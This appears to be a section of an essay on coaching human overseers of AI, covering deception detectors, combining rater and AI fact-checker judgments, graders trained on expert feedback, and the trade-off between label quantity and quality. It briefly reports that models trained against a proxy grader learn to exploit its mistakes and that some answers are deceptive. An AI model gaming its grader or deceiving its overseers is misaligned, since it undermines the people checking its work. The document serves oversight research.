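With the best detector, coaching adds 16 percentage points instead of a fifth of a point, but a detector that good may leave reviewers with little to do. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged answer without review. When false alarms were rare, this worked about as well as paying for expert reviewers. In the example, it would throw away 2,970 honest answers out of 990,000, a loss that a developer collecting training data could easily accept.

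People are harder to replace when a false alarm has serious consequences, or when the detector is only fairly good. They also have to label the examples the detector learns from. In one calculation by Cundy and Gleave, where a tenth of the answers were deceptive, finding enough lies to train the detector took about 30,000 of the 40,680 expensive labels.

These results come from a rather artificial dataset in which the lie is always apparent from the conversation, so a program that read only the text could have spotted it. A lie detector would also presumably miss honest mistakes, which make up much of what overseers have to catch.

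### Combining people's ratings with a model's

Another way to decide what people should see is to use the model's own uncertainty. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and rated sentences as accurate or inaccurate. It rated each sentence up to 50 times, took the majority verdict and used the level of agreement as its confidence. The answer key came from people with special training in fact-checking, with three assigned to each sentence.

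The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while ordinary paid raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters could make some mistakes and still improve accuracy because the AI was often wrong on those sentences.

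Showing raters the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its conclusions, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, with about 29% fewer errors than the AI made alone. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall.

In a later round, the raters' average accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%, closing 60% of the original gap to the AI. This wasn't a controlled coaching experiment. Some of the raters had worked on other fact-checking tasks in the meantime, weaker ones may have dropped out, and the only feedback Jain and colleagues describe is a short quiz before the task.

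Even so, the improvement shows how much skill matters once people see only the doubtful cases. Individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% in an earlier round to 74.1%. Having one person rate each sentence would add 1.0 percentage point to the AI's overall accuracy at the lower figure, and adds 2.0 at the higher one. With one practised rater per sentence, combined accuracy was 89.7%, slightly better than with a majority vote of about five less practised raters. The quotations no longer helped the practised raters, and seeing everything the AI had produced lowered their accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%.

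Coaching can't help raters catch errors they never see. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences where it was confident, so no person reviewed them. Even perfect raters would have brought the combined accuracy to only 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

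### Graders trained on expert feedback

A proxy grader that imitates human judges can grade every output, including those where the model is confidently wrong, but a model trained against it eventually learns to exploit its mistakes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to correct the grader before this went too far, using as little expert time as possible.

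1. An expert writes detailed feedback on a batch of outputs and scores them.
2. The grader trains on that feedback until it can imitate the expert's judgments.
3. The model trains for a few hundred steps on the grader's scores.
4. The expert assesses fresh outputs from the improved model, and the grader trains on those before the model continues.

A stronger AI model stood in for the human expert. In one setting, the small model Qwen3-8B learned to write stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan a first experiment for proposals in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Ye and Benton compared the results with training in which the expert scored every output. That training took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the expert's scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans.

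| Method | Improvement recovered, stories | Improvement recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with feedback or a scoring guide in its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader trained on feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

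Better instructions helped the grader with the stories but not with the research plans. Training the grader worked in both settings but took a lot of feedback. The lighter version of this training for research plans began with 3,000 expert reports and added 1,500 at each update. If each report took a person half an hour, the first batch would take 1,500 hours, which is two and a half days for a team of 100 or about 250 days for one specialist.

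A grader that learned only from the expert's scores became exploitable within 200 training steps after every update, while one that learned only from the expert's written comments did as well as one that learned from both. If overseers' judgments will be used to train a grader, a coach should therefore teach them to explain what is wrong with an output as well as to score it. Selecting outputs for the expert to assess, such as those the grader judged least consistently, worked no better than choosing them at random.

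Coaching could be far more valuable if a grader learns from the coached people and reviews all of the million outputs. Suppose the grader catches two-thirds as large a share of faults as its teachers do. It would then catch 40% of all faults if its teachers were uncoached and 60% if they were coached. At a fault rate of 1%, coaching the same 100 people would lead to 2,000 more faults being caught each day, compared with 22 more without the grader.

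Nobody has shown that a grader trained to imitate coached overseers gains the benefits of their coaching. Ye and Benton treated the expert's verdict as the truth, so they couldn't test what happens when the expert is wrong. They also studied only two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method. Human experts get tired, and probably disagree with each other more than one model disagrees with itself. If overseers share a blind spot, a grader that imitates them well will have it too, and will apply it to every output.

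### When fewer, better labels are worth more

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many hasty judgments or a few careful ones. Shlegeris suggested that the best choice might shift towards careful judgments if larger models can learn from fewer examples. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off by training Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no questions. They set hypothetical prices of one dollar for a correct label and ten cents for a label from a much weaker model.

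With budgets of $64 or less, spending everything on cheap labels worked best. From $256 to $512, buying many cheap labels followed by some good ones worked best. From $1,024 upwards, buying only good labels worked best. Cheap labels help at first because they point the model in roughly the right direction, but after enough of them, each additional one adds very little.

Model size also mattered. On a set of exam questions, 256 good labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 had learned, but even 1,024 didn't reliably do the same for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only about ten, although differences in how OpenAI trains it may partly explain that. This is weak but encouraging evidence for Shlegeris's suggestion. All of these questions had answer keys, and the models had probably already learned much of the material, so the prices at which label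 quality matters more than quantity could be very different for research plans.

Coaching improves labels and does not necessarily make each one slower to produce. If errors are random, the useful information in a yes-or-no label that is right with probability a is roughly proportional to (2a − 1)², which ranges from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a label that is always right. The rise from 75.1% to 82.7% among Jain and colleagues' raters therefore gave each label about 70% more useful information. But raters' average speed fell from 25 sentences an hour in the first round to 13 in the later round. Much of the slowdown may have come from reading the AI's material, which most of the later groups saw. If practice alone had caused it, practice would have reduced the useful information raters produced per hour.

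Errors that raters share are a stronger reason for coaching. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and erred independently, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. With slightly more than five raters per sentence, the actual majority verdict was right only 80.6% of the time (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%), so the raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences. Buying more labels from the same kind of people won't correct those mistakes, but coaching might if it concentrates on the sentences most raters get wrong.

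The course also takes time away from labelling. If ten hours of coaching made each label worth 70% more without slowing anyone down, overseers would make up for the lost labelling after about 14 hours of further work. Coaching is therefore worthwhile for an overseer who will judge the same kind of output for months, but not for someone hired for a day.
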